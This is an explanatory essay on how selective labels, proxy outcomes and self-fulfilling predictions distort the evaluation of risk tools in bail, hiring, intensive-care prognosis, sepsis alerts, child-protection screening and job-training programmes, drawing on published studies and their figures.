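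M(tool) includes people whom judges jailed, so selective labels are a problem again. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by drawing a graph for each cutoff on the risk score. Each point showed, for one judge, the share of defendants below the cutoff who were released and the share of those released who misbehaved. Because defendants were assigned to judges roughly at random, a line through the points, extended to a release rate of 100%, estimates the share who would misbehave if everyone below the cutoff were released. Many judges already released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line usually didn't have to extend far beyond the data.

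By this estimate, 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and on average they raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% did better than the tool. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although that figure has a standard error of 14 points. The version that Angelova and colleagues published in 2025 reports the same shares of judges doing better and worse than the tool.

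In this city, unlike in the example of the 100 defendants, the people in jail may have been less risky than the people released. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among released defendants and an estimated 14.7% for all defendants. With 83% released, this implies that about 9% of those in jail would have committed misconduct if released. The margin of error is wide, but the estimate gives no sign that judges were jailing the most dangerous people.

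The results depend heavily on the lines in the graphs. Without the random assignment of judges or any assumption about how many jailed defendants would have misbehaved, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anything from 0% to 98%. A more cautious version of the analysis extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge, and assumed that either none or all of the defendants beyond that point would have misbehaved. Even then, at least 87% of judges did worse than the tool. Weighting each offence by its cost to society put the figure at 91%, so the judges were apparently not accepting more minor failures to prevent serious ones.

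The judges in this city also had little chance to learn anything extra. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. A judge who questions defendants at length might do better. The less favourable result for the tool in Dane County may partly reflect a difference in method, because that comparison took the tool's recommendations as they stood, including their strictness.

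Years of experience did not predict which judges did well, which makes sense if experience brings so little usable feedback. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, which included every judge who was not clearly worse than the tool. Better and worse judges overruled the tool about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on file, so they probably differed in how they used information the tool didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants just after a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

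Estimates of individual judges' performance were generally too imprecise, even with more than three years of data, to reliably separate the best judges, so that only they could overrule the tool. Performance was fairly stable, though, with a correlation of 0.64 between the first and second halves of each judge's cases after allowing for noise.

### Choosing uncertain candidates in order to learn

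Employers have the same problem with the applicants they reject, but they can reduce it by deliberately choosing some applicants they are unsure of. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company rejected 95% of applicants based on their CVs, and 90% of its interviews led to no hire.

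An ordinary screening model picks the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired. If the company has rarely interviewed people with a certain background, the model has little evidence about them. It may give them low scores and so never get any more evidence, much like the manager who abandons a new process after one bad result. Li and colleagues compared such a model with one that adds a bonus for uncertainty:

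score = predicted chance of being hired + α × B

B = √((X − X̄)′ V⁻¹ (X − X̄))

X is the list of an applicant's recorded characteristics, X̄ is the average applicant, and V measures how much each characteristic varied in the training data. B is therefore large for people who are unusual in ways that were rare in that data. The researchers set α to 1.96, which makes the score roughly the top of a 95% confidence interval. If two applicants both have a predicted chance of 10%, but B is 0.01 for one and 0.05 for the other, their scores are about 12% and 20%, and the less familiar applicant gets the interview. The interview's result is then added to the data, and the bonus for similar people shrinks.

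| Who chose the interviewees | Estimated share hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Ordinary model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Model with a bonus for uncertainty | 27% | 24.3% |

Both models did far better than the recruiters. The exploring model did five points worse than the other, which suggests how much exploration reduced its performance over the 16 months tested. In theory, what it learns should make up for that loss later, particularly if the applicants change. Li and colleagues simulated changes in applicants' quality and found that the exploring model learned about those changes more effectively.

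Nobody ran either model at the company, so selective labels affected this study too. If the exploring model selected 50 theatre graduates for interview and the recruiters had interviewed only five, the model could learn only from those five. The hiring rates in the table assume that recruiters knew little that wasn't in the data. That assumption is more plausible for recruiters than for judges, because the recruiters never met the applicants. Applicants were also assigned to strict or lenient recruiters at random, and those whom strict recruiters chose did no better at interview, so strict recruiters don't seem to have been better at spotting talent. A harder limitation is that "hired" records the company's own opinion, and there was very little information about how people performed in the job.

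### Why courts can hardly do the same

When an employer explores, it risks a few hours of staff time, and the applicant gains an opportunity. To explore, a court has to release people it considers dangerous, and one of them may rob or kill someone. The court can't offset this risk by experimenting with detention, because jailing someone yields no information about what they would have done if released.

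The law also makes it hard to release defendants in order to learn from the outcomes. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city may consider only the defendant's risk of misconduct, not how much the court would learn from a release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that some defendants may not be eligible for bail at all. Even the most lenient judge could not release such defendants, so the court would never see outcomes for them. A court could limit the danger by drawing lots only among defendants just above the cutoff, who are barely riskier than those it already releases, but it would then have to tell some of them that they were in jail because they had lost the draw.

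Courts have instead had disagreement between judges, which produces some of the same information by accident. Handing the decision over completely would end that. With a single score and a fixed cutoff, the court would detain everyone above the cutoff and could not discover that the score was wrong about them. In the mid-Atlantic city, the overrides that made decisions worse on average were also the only evidence about the people the tool recommended detaining.

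## Prognosis in intensive care, where the decision changes the outcome

When a person's heart stops, the brain goes without oxygen until the heart restarts. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* (Benghanem, Pruvost-Robieux and colleagues, 2026) reports that many resuscitated patients stay in a coma, and that nearly half of the survivors are still unconscious after three days. Doctors and the family then have to decide whether to continue life support. They rely mainly on a forecast of how far the patient will recover, and on their sense of what disability the patient would have accepted. Most deaths from brain injury after cardiac arrest happen because doctors expected a poor recovery and withdrew life support, according to the American Heart Association's *Part 11* (2025), a guideline on care after resuscitation.

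Suppose a model marks 100 comatose patients as hopeless. Doctors withdraw life support from all of them, and they all die. The hospital would then record 100 correct predictions out of 100, even if 20 of those patients would have recovered with more treatment.

A court at least knows that it has no outcome for the defendants it keeps in jail. A hospital has a quick, unambiguous outcome for every patient, so nothing prompts anyone to look for a mistake. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* illustrates this with Hans, a 62-year-old whose doctors and family agree to let him die after a poor prognosis. The decision may be reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will ever learn from the error.

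Nobody knows how many real patients are like the 20 in the example. HealthDay (2025) describes a study of 2,391 comatose patients in which Jonathan Elmer and colleagues asked experts to review the deaths that followed withdrawal of life support. The experts thought most of those patients had at least a 1% chance of recovery. That is a low threshold, and no one can check the experts' estimates or the original prognoses, because the patients died after treatment was withdrawn.

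### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

Computer scientists use the term performative prediction for a forecast that alters what it forecasts. A prognosis in intensive care usually affects the patient because doctors act on it. Some performative forecasts are self-fulfilling, like the typhoid predictions of the physician who carried the disease from patient to patient. Others are self-defeating because people act to prevent the predicted outcome.

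*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a self-fulfilling prediction. ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, is scarce and risky, so a hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 estimates a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant. The hospital therefore stops offering them ECMO, and more of them die. When engineers retrain the model in 2025, its estimate falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved enough by then to save some of these patients, but none of them receives it, so the new data don't show the improvement.

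Further retraining would not change the 0% estimate, because it matches the outcomes that the model's own use produces. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) examines when repeated retraining stops changing a model in this way. Such a model can predict outcomes perfectly even when the policy based on it causes deaths.

Self-defeating predictions cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a model predicts that each of 100 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has a 60% chance of dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give them fluids and hydrocortisone, and only 20 develop the problem. The model seems to have overestimated the risk threefold, although 60 may have developed it without treatment. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might switch it off.

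### How a harmful model can look accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out when a model can harm patients and still look accurate after a hospital starts using it. Accuracy here means the AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients. If the model predicts survival, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

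In their main example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to keep it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the people it was helping. With invented figures for 100 patients of each type, the result might be:

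| Policy | Slow-growing tumours: alive at six months | Fast-growing tumours: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people have died, and the AUC has gone up because the gap between the two groups is wider.

The mathematical result rests on three conditions:

- Before the model, doctors treated all these patients or none of them.
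- With the model, they treat one group and leave the other untreated.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

If doctors then reserve the treatment for patients with a good prognosis, and the treatment lowers nobody's chance of survival, the AUC cannot fall, however good or bad the model was to begin with. Whether the change does harm depends on the earlier policy. If doctors used to treat everyone, patients with a poor prognosis lose a treatment that helped them. The same rise in AUC can accompany a benefit if doctors used to treat nobody, because patients with a good prognosis now get the treatment. In simulations with treatments that help on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases without assuming extreme effects, some of them with a rise in AUC of more than 0.1.

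Another common test is calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 40% of the patients with a predicted 40% chance of survival do survive. The radiotherapy model would fail this test after the change, since only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive. The sepsis model that prevented low blood pressure would fail it too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction has made no difference to outcomes.

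Where doctors already withdraw life support from a certain type of patient, a model trained on the resulting deaths can stay well calibrated while the hospital continues the practice, even if the practice is wrong.

The proof covers a simple case, in which patients differ in a single yes-or-no characteristic and all were treated the same way before the model was introduced. Intensive care doctors varied treatment between patients long before they had models, so the result doesn't apply directly to life support. It still counts against monitoring a medical model by its accuracy alone, which is roughly what van Amsterdam and colleagues think American and European regulators plan to do.

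### Sepsis alerts that follow the doctor

A model's accuracy can also be misleading when doctors' decisions affect its forecasts. Many hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, since early treatment saves lives. If the software's inputs include antibiotic orders, its score may rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis, in which case the alert is correct but of little use.

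*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested one of the most widely used models in American hospitals, made by the software company Epic. The model produces a score every 20 minutes. The study covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. The researchers evaluated the model three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions. The strictest evaluation counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

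| Predictions included | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

By the strictest measure, a patient the model flagged was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient in the hospital.

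Part of the fall occurs simply because less information is available early in a stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and relied on things like vital signs and past visits. Its AUC also fell between the second and third tests, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further. The strictest test may also be slightly too strict, because an alert that comes after a blood test but before antibiotics could still speed up treatment. When the researchers included all predictions made before the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUC was 0.55, which is still poor.

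The study covered a single medical centre, and it tested the model's predictions but not whether its alerts helped patients. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations, with different workflows, had published evidence that the model improved outcomes.

### Trials and predictions under a stated treatment

The most direct remedy is to test the decision rule as a drug is tested. In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which hospitals or teams get the model, then compare how many patients recover. In the example of the 100 patients, hospitals that kept treating such people would have 20 more survivors per hundred, which would make the harm obvious.

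This works only if doctors at the comparison hospitals make different decisions. If they were already withdrawing life support from the same kinds of patients, the trial would find no difference, even if both groups were making the same mistake. Balcarcel and colleagues add that such trials are expensive and sometimes unethical, and can take so long that the model is out of date by the end.

Another remedy is to change the question the model answers. An ordinary model estimates the chance of recovery given the patient's characteristics, x, and whatever doctors happened to do for similar patients:

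P(recovery | x) = P(continue | x) × P(recovery | x, continue) + P(withdraw | x) × P(recovery | x, withdraw)

Suppose 20% of patients with a certain profile recover if life support continues and none recover if it stops. If doctors continued it for only 10% of them, the ordinary model will predict a 2% recovery rate (0.1 × 20%). Prediction under a stated treatment instead estimates the chance of recovery if life support continues, which is 20%.

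The data for this ideally come from randomised trials. With ordinary hospital records, a statistician can give extra weight to the patients whose treatment continued, so that ten of them stand in for a hundred. But, as with released defendants, the ten may differ from the rest in ways the records don't show, such as a slight movement that a doctor noticed. If doctors withdrew life support from everyone with the profile, the records contain no patients to weight. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that an AI system could give less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions had influenced, but this approach runs into the same shortage of data.

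### Waiting and combining tests

Current guidance tries to make the forecast itself more reliable. The American Heart Association recommends that doctors never rely on a single finding, and that they wait at least 72 hours after the patient's temperature is normal and sedation has stopped before drawing the results together. For patients whom doctors have cooled, that usually means at least five days after resuscitation. The *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine guidelines 2025* (2025) also set a 72-hour minimum, counted from resuscitation. They treat a poor outcome as likely if a patient who is still unconscious then has at least two of six signs, which *The neurological phoenix* lists:

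- no reflexes in the pupils and corneas;
- no response in the brain's cortex, on either side, to electrical stimulation of a nerve;
- a brain-wave recording (EEG) that is nearly flat, or nearly flat between bursts;
- a high or rising blood level of NSE, a protein that damaged nerve cells release;
- continuous jerking of the body for at least 30 minutes, within the first 72 hours;
- extensive damage on a brain scan.

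If two tests each gave a falsely hopeless result for 5% of the patients who would recover, and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong for only 0.25% of those patients. But errors can share a cause. Lingering sedation, for example, can suppress both reflexes and brain waves, which is one reason for the wait.

Waiting also gives patients who recover slowly time to improve. Some wake 12 to 25 days after resuscitation, according to Benghanem and colleagues. But waiting doesn't show what would have happened to the patients who die when treatment is withdrawn at the end of it, and neither does using an independent assessor. *Continuous deep sedation versus minimal sedation after cardiac arrest and resuscitation (SED‐CARE)*, a trial protocol, assigns the prognosis to an outside doctor who doesn't know which treatment the patient received and gives no advice on withdrawal. This prevents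 knowledge of the treatment from influencing the prognosis, but the family and the hospital's doctors can still act on that prognosis.

### Patients whose treatment continued

The best check on these tests comes from patients who had bad results but stayed on life support. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, ranging from full recovery to moderate disability.

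The researchers used four of the signs above: reflexes, nerve response, EEG and NSE. Of the 15 patients with at least two bad results in the first week, one recovered. That patient's bad results were for reflexes and EEG, and both had cleared up by the second week. When doctors used the latest tests from the first two weeks, 16 patients had at least two bad results, and none of them recovered. Repeating the tests made wrong predictions less likely. Relying on each patient's first reflex test would have wrongly predicted a poor outcome for 18% of those who recovered, compared with 3% for the last test.

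Sixteen patients are too few to settle the question. Even if 10% of such patients could recover, nearly a fifth of groups that size would include no recoveries. The study also left out patients whose life support was withdrawn early, and the question is whether those patients could have recovered. Goetze and colleagues found that their test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly under continued care, which makes it less likely that many would have recovered.

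Larger studies in South Korea and Italy, where doctors did not withdraw life support, also found no false alarms for any recommended pair of tests. At another hospital, some patients stayed on treatment despite poor findings, and long-term follow-up found no unexpected late recoveries (*Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation*). Together these studies are fairly good evidence that two or more bad results, from tests done properly and at the right time, identify patients who will not recover.

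But the tests settle the prognosis for only a minority of patients. In the German study, 29 of the 53 patients with no bad result in the first week still had a poor outcome. *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, 2025) matched patients from countries that did and did not allow withdrawal. Among those with an uncertain prognosis, good outcomes were less common where doctors could withdraw life support. Matching can't rule out other differences between the countries, but premature withdrawal would produce this pattern. When tests are inconclusive or disagree, the American guideline allows doctors to keep observing the patient and repeat the tests. A model could replace that uncertainty with a precise figure, such as a 6% chance of recovery, but nobody could check the figure unless hospitals kept treating some of the patients who received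 it.

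## Child protection hotlines, where the outcome itself is disputed

In child protection, people may still disagree about a decision after they have seen its result, whereas nobody disputes whether a comatose patient died, even if doctors misjudged the patient's chances. When a court takes a child from their parents, the child may have escaped serious abuse, or may have lost a safe home because the family was poor. The records show a removal either way. A child who stays at home may be safe, or may be suffering unseen.

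### From a phone call to a score

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. US hotlines receive more than four million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, and Allegheny's receive about 15,000 of them, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). State law obliges the county to investigate any allegation of abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate the other calls, which are mostly about neglect, and the score counts only for those. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe what happens to them. (The second and third of these researchers helped to build the tool.)

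1. A call screener reviews the allegation and can look the family up in the county's data warehouse, which holds records such as arrests and past stays in foster care.
2. The screener runs the tool, which draws on hundreds of items in those records and shows a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20.
3. A supervisor sees the score and the screener's recommendation, and decides whether to investigate.
4. If the answer is yes, a different caseworker visits the home. In severe cases a court may then order the child's removal.

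An investigation is the default for the highest scores, but the supervisor can override it. In the tool's first two years, about a quarter of the children in these calls had scores that high.

Screeners get almost no feedback. They don't learn what happened to the families they recommended for investigation, or to the others.

### What the score predicts

The score estimates how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years if the county investigates. Until late 2018, the tool had a second model, which predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Screeners saw the higher of the two scores.

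The county has described the target in several ways. Allegheny County (2019) accurately called it a later foster care placement. The current web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, calls it the likelihood of "harm within two years". The county cares about harm, but a child can be harmed without being removed, and a court can remove a child who was in no danger.

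Whether a child is removed also depends partly on the agency's own later decisions. The agency chooses which families to investigate, and its caseworker judges how dangerous the home is before a court becomes involved. A model trained on removals therefore learns what the agency tends to do, including its mistakes. Its labels are also selective, as in the bail cases, because the agency rarely finds grounds to remove a child from a family it never visited.

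Suppose 10% of the children in each of two neighbourhoods suffer serious neglect. In the first, families depend on public clinics and benefit offices whose staff report what they see, so the agency finds and removes half of the neglected children. In the second, it finds and removes a fifth. Even if the agency never removes a child by mistake, the removal rates will differ, at 5% in the first neighbourhood and 2% in the second. A model that predicts removal perfectly will rate the first neighbourhood two and a half times as risky, although the children there are no more likely to be neglected.

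The inputs can have the same flaw. The first version of the tool used records of public assistance, publicly funded mental health care, criminal justice and earlier dealings with the agency. A parent who pays a private therapist doesn't appear in the mental health records, while one who uses a public clinic does. A needless investigation can also become part of a family's record and raise its next score.

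The tool's builders had few better options than removal. In *Better Together?*, a study of a similar tool, Grimon and Mills (2025) explain that removal is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's files.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

A proxy outcome is a measurable result used in place of the one that matters. Most prediction tools need one, and the choice of proxy can matter more than anything else about the model. The best-known demonstration is from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments.

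The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs. The software predicted each patient's costs for the following year, which are usually higher for sicker people. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, perhaps because they had more trouble getting to appointments or less trust in doctors. The software therefore rated them as healthier than they were, even though race was not among its inputs.

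Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. They then simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients above that score with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the list from 17.7% to 46.5%.

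Anyone who checked the software against its own target would have found little wrong. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059.

The researchers also trained three new models on the same data, changing only the outcome each one predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
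|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three seem like reasonable measures of need, yet one selects almost twice as many Black patients as another. When the manufacturer and the researchers worked together on a target combining health and cost, the excess of chronic illness among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same score, fell by 84%.

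Doctors made the final choice for many patients but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the health system had chosen at random among patients with equal scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised their share to 26.9%.

This problem was fairly easy to fix because the hospital already had diagnoses and blood tests to use instead of cost, but child protection agencies have no comparable test for neglect.

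### When the tool showed the wrong scores

A software fault in the first version of Allegheny County's screening tool turned some inputs into zeros, so screeners saw wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls between August 2016 and December 2017 and checked whether the wrong scores had misled the screeners.

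Staff often did not follow the mistaken scores. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Staff investigated 66% of all the calls that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They did take the tool into account, since they investigated more high-scoring families and fewer low-scoring ones after its introduction.

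De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could still open the original records and had learned the job before the tool arrived. A later study, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), found no evidence that more experienced workers were better at making up for the tool's errors.

This is good evidence that people can catch a faulty input when they can see the correct record. It is much weaker evidence that they can tell when a correctly calculated score is wrong about a family, because the researchers used the recalculated score as their standard. As another check, they looked at which investigated families with mid-range scores went on to receive services. More than half of those whose scores had been too low did, compared with 15% of the rest, but the agency also decides which families to offer services.

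### Racial disparities with and without the workers' discretion

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked what would have happened if the tool had decided alone, with every score of 15 or more leading to an investigation. After the county sent them corrected data, they repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

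| Corrected data | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap | Decisions counted as accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points | 48.4% |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points | 50.4% |

The original gaps were 20 and 9 points, so that result held up. The simulated policy investigates more children overall, which could explain part of the difference, but the relative gap is also larger. Black children would have been 36% more likely than White children to be investigated under the tool alone, and were 16% more likely with the workers involved. In interviews, workers said they weighed everything they knew about a call and allowed for the tool's limitations.

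The first analysis found the tool alone more accurate than the workers, by 51.0% to 46.5%, but the correction reversed the order. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that nobody could say which was better. They also doubted the measure of accuracy, which was based on the tool's own targets. It scored workers on "a game they are not actually playing", because they were trying to judge something else.

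Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the county never meant the tool to decide alone, and instead compare the periods before and after its introduction. Before the tool, calls about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and they estimate that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. The corrected figures from Stapleton and colleagues, which cover a shorter period, show the gap falling by less, from 7.8 points to 7.1. Both studies suggest that workers' decisions were no more racially unequal with the tool than without it.

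Whether a smaller gap between Black and White children is better depends on how many children in each group were really in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that missed cases and needless investigations both became less common for Black and White children, but they identify those errors by whether children were later removed from their homes.

### Measuring harm in hospital records

Grimon and Mills avoided this circularity by using records from outside the agency. Their trial covered 4,681 children in a Colorado county with a similar tool, which also predicted removal within two years. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the county randomly assigned households to have their scores shown or hidden when a team of about five social workers discussed whether to investigate.

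The researchers then looked for the children in hospital records across the state, starting 30 days after the decision. They combined six counts into an index of harm: urgent admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, visits involving drugs or alcohol, deliberate injuries and confirmed maltreatment. Children whose scores the team could see did 0.05 standard deviations better on the index (p = 0.046). For comparison, children removed from home during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations worse off than the others. Admissions for injury fell by 21%, from about 0.17 per child to 0.13, though luck could more easily explain that result (p = 0.068).

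Neither new reports to the agency nor removals fell detectably, although the trial was too small to rule out even a large change in removals. A trial that relied on the agency's own records would probably have concluded that the tool made no difference. Hospital records are still a proxy outcome, since they include ordinary accidents and miss neglected children whom nobody takes to a doctor. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists many outcomes, and the researchers had not fixed in advance how to combine the six counts. The p-values are also close to the usual 0.05 threshold, so the finding needs to be replicated.

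Surprisingly, the tool seems to have helped without leading teams to investigate more families, or more of the high-scoring ones. The children they decided not to investigate had fewer of these hospital visits afterwards, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. The tool summarised a family's history but used no information about the current allegation. Notes from the meetings show that teams with the score talked more about siblings, custody and recent changes. Perhaps they spent less effort piecing together the history and more on what it meant for the current call.

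Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the tool's favour, that children whom the workers investigated but whose scores fell below this cutoff would have been as well off without a visit. Even under this assumption, the tool alone did no better than the teams that used it. The difference was too small to prove that the teams were better, but automation would have needed a clear advantage to justify giving up what the workers knew.

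### Consistency and surveillance

Supporters of these tools first point to the failings of the old system. Before 2016, Allegheny's screeners had hundreds of pieces of data available and little guidance on how to use them, and the county couldn't tell whether they had looked at the data. Grimon and Mills calculate that most California children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment between 2014 and 2019 had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. A tool can produce a score in seconds, and it weighs the same facts the same way every time. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps varied less between workers after the tool was introduced.

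Critics argue that the tools turn past surveillance into a reason for more of it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that the child welfare system puts families at risk by watching them too closely and making arbitrary decisions about them, and that the algorithm then takes on the system's biases. Allegheny County dropped public assistance from the inputs in the second version of its tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that, among families the tool should have flagged, those in poorer neighbourhoods were no more likely to face an investigation. This finding is reassuring about the workers, but it doesn't show whether the tool flags too many poor families.

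Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that poverty is strongly linked to maltreatment and probably helps cause it, so higher scores for poor families may be correct. But a correct prediction doesn't determine the right response. Calls about neglect sometimes reflect poverty rather than abuse, as the Associated Press (2017) reported from Allegheny, and a family that can't afford heating may need money more than a caseworker's visit.

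The other main objection is that mistakes stay hidden. Families whom the Colorado county decides not to investigate often never learn that anyone reported them. If an abused child gets a low score and nobody visits, the error is discovered only if someone calls again or the child reaches a hospital. A wrongful removal looks like a successful prediction. All of this was equally true of human screeners, and researchers can at least check stored scores, which is how they were able to study the faulty ones. However, a fault in the tool can affect calls across the whole county, not just those handled by one careless screener.

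### Where the tools stand

In October 2026, Allegheny County's web page still described the tool as in use. An American Civil Liberties Union survey in 2021 found that 26 states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare. Los Angeles County and Illinois dropped tools from private companies after short trials, because the error rates were high and outsiders couldn't see how the tools worked. Los Angeles later turned to the team behind Allegheny's tool. Oregon abandoned its own tool in 2022, which Grimon and Mills link to worries about bias. According to *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, by the technology vendor CAI, the US Department of Justice began a review in 2023 after families complained that disability diagnoses seemed to be raising their scores in Allegheny.

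*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second randomised trial, with a different pattern from Colorado's. Supervisors in Northampton County received a score for deciding which of 4,752 referred children needed closer scrutiny. They placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. Fewer reports may mean less maltreatment, but children in foster care have also left the homes that people were reporting. Retraining a model on these extra placements could create the same kind of loop as in the ECMO example.

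Risk scores have had less influence on workers elsewhere. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score contradicted their own view, they tended to dismiss it as relying too much on the family's past, and they rarely changed the decision.

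## Job training and other programmes whose effects take years to appear

Establishing whether someone has a job is much easier than establishing whether a child is safe at home. But the full effect of a job training programme may take years to appear, and officials have to decide long before then whether to expand it.

California's GAIN programme (Greater Avenues for Independence) tried to move people from welfare into work. MDRC's *GAIN* reports on its effects in six counties, using data on 33,000 people who entered between early 1988 and mid-1990. Access to the programme's services was randomly assigned. Riverside County urged people to take any job they could find, while other counties put more effort into education and training. Riverside became well known for raising earnings the most. But *The Long-Term Gains from GAIN* (Hotz, Imbens and Klerman) found that the early advantage of "work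 first" programmes over training later disappeared. An official who compared the counties after two years would have overrated Riverside's approach.

### Predicting nine years from eighteen months

A surrogate is an early result that stands in for a late one, as the size of a tumour may stand in for survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into a single prediction:

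1. Find older records that include both early and late outcomes.
2. Use them to fit a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early ones and from people's backgrounds. The formula's prediction for a person is the surrogate index.
3. Run a trial of the new programme, and calculate the index for everyone in it as soon as the early outcomes are in.
4. Subtract the comparison group's average index from the programme group's.

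In symbols:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], estimated from the older records

estimated effect = average μ in the programme group − average μ in the comparison group

Y is the late outcome, S is the early outcomes, and X is background facts such as past earnings. Suppose, in the older records, people who worked in the first quarter spent 5 percentage points more of the next nine years in work than similar people who did not, and working in the sixth quarter added 30 points. If a new programme raises employment by 5 points in the first quarter and 12 points in the sixth, its predicted long-term effect is 0.05 × 5 + 0.30 × 12, or about 3.9 points.

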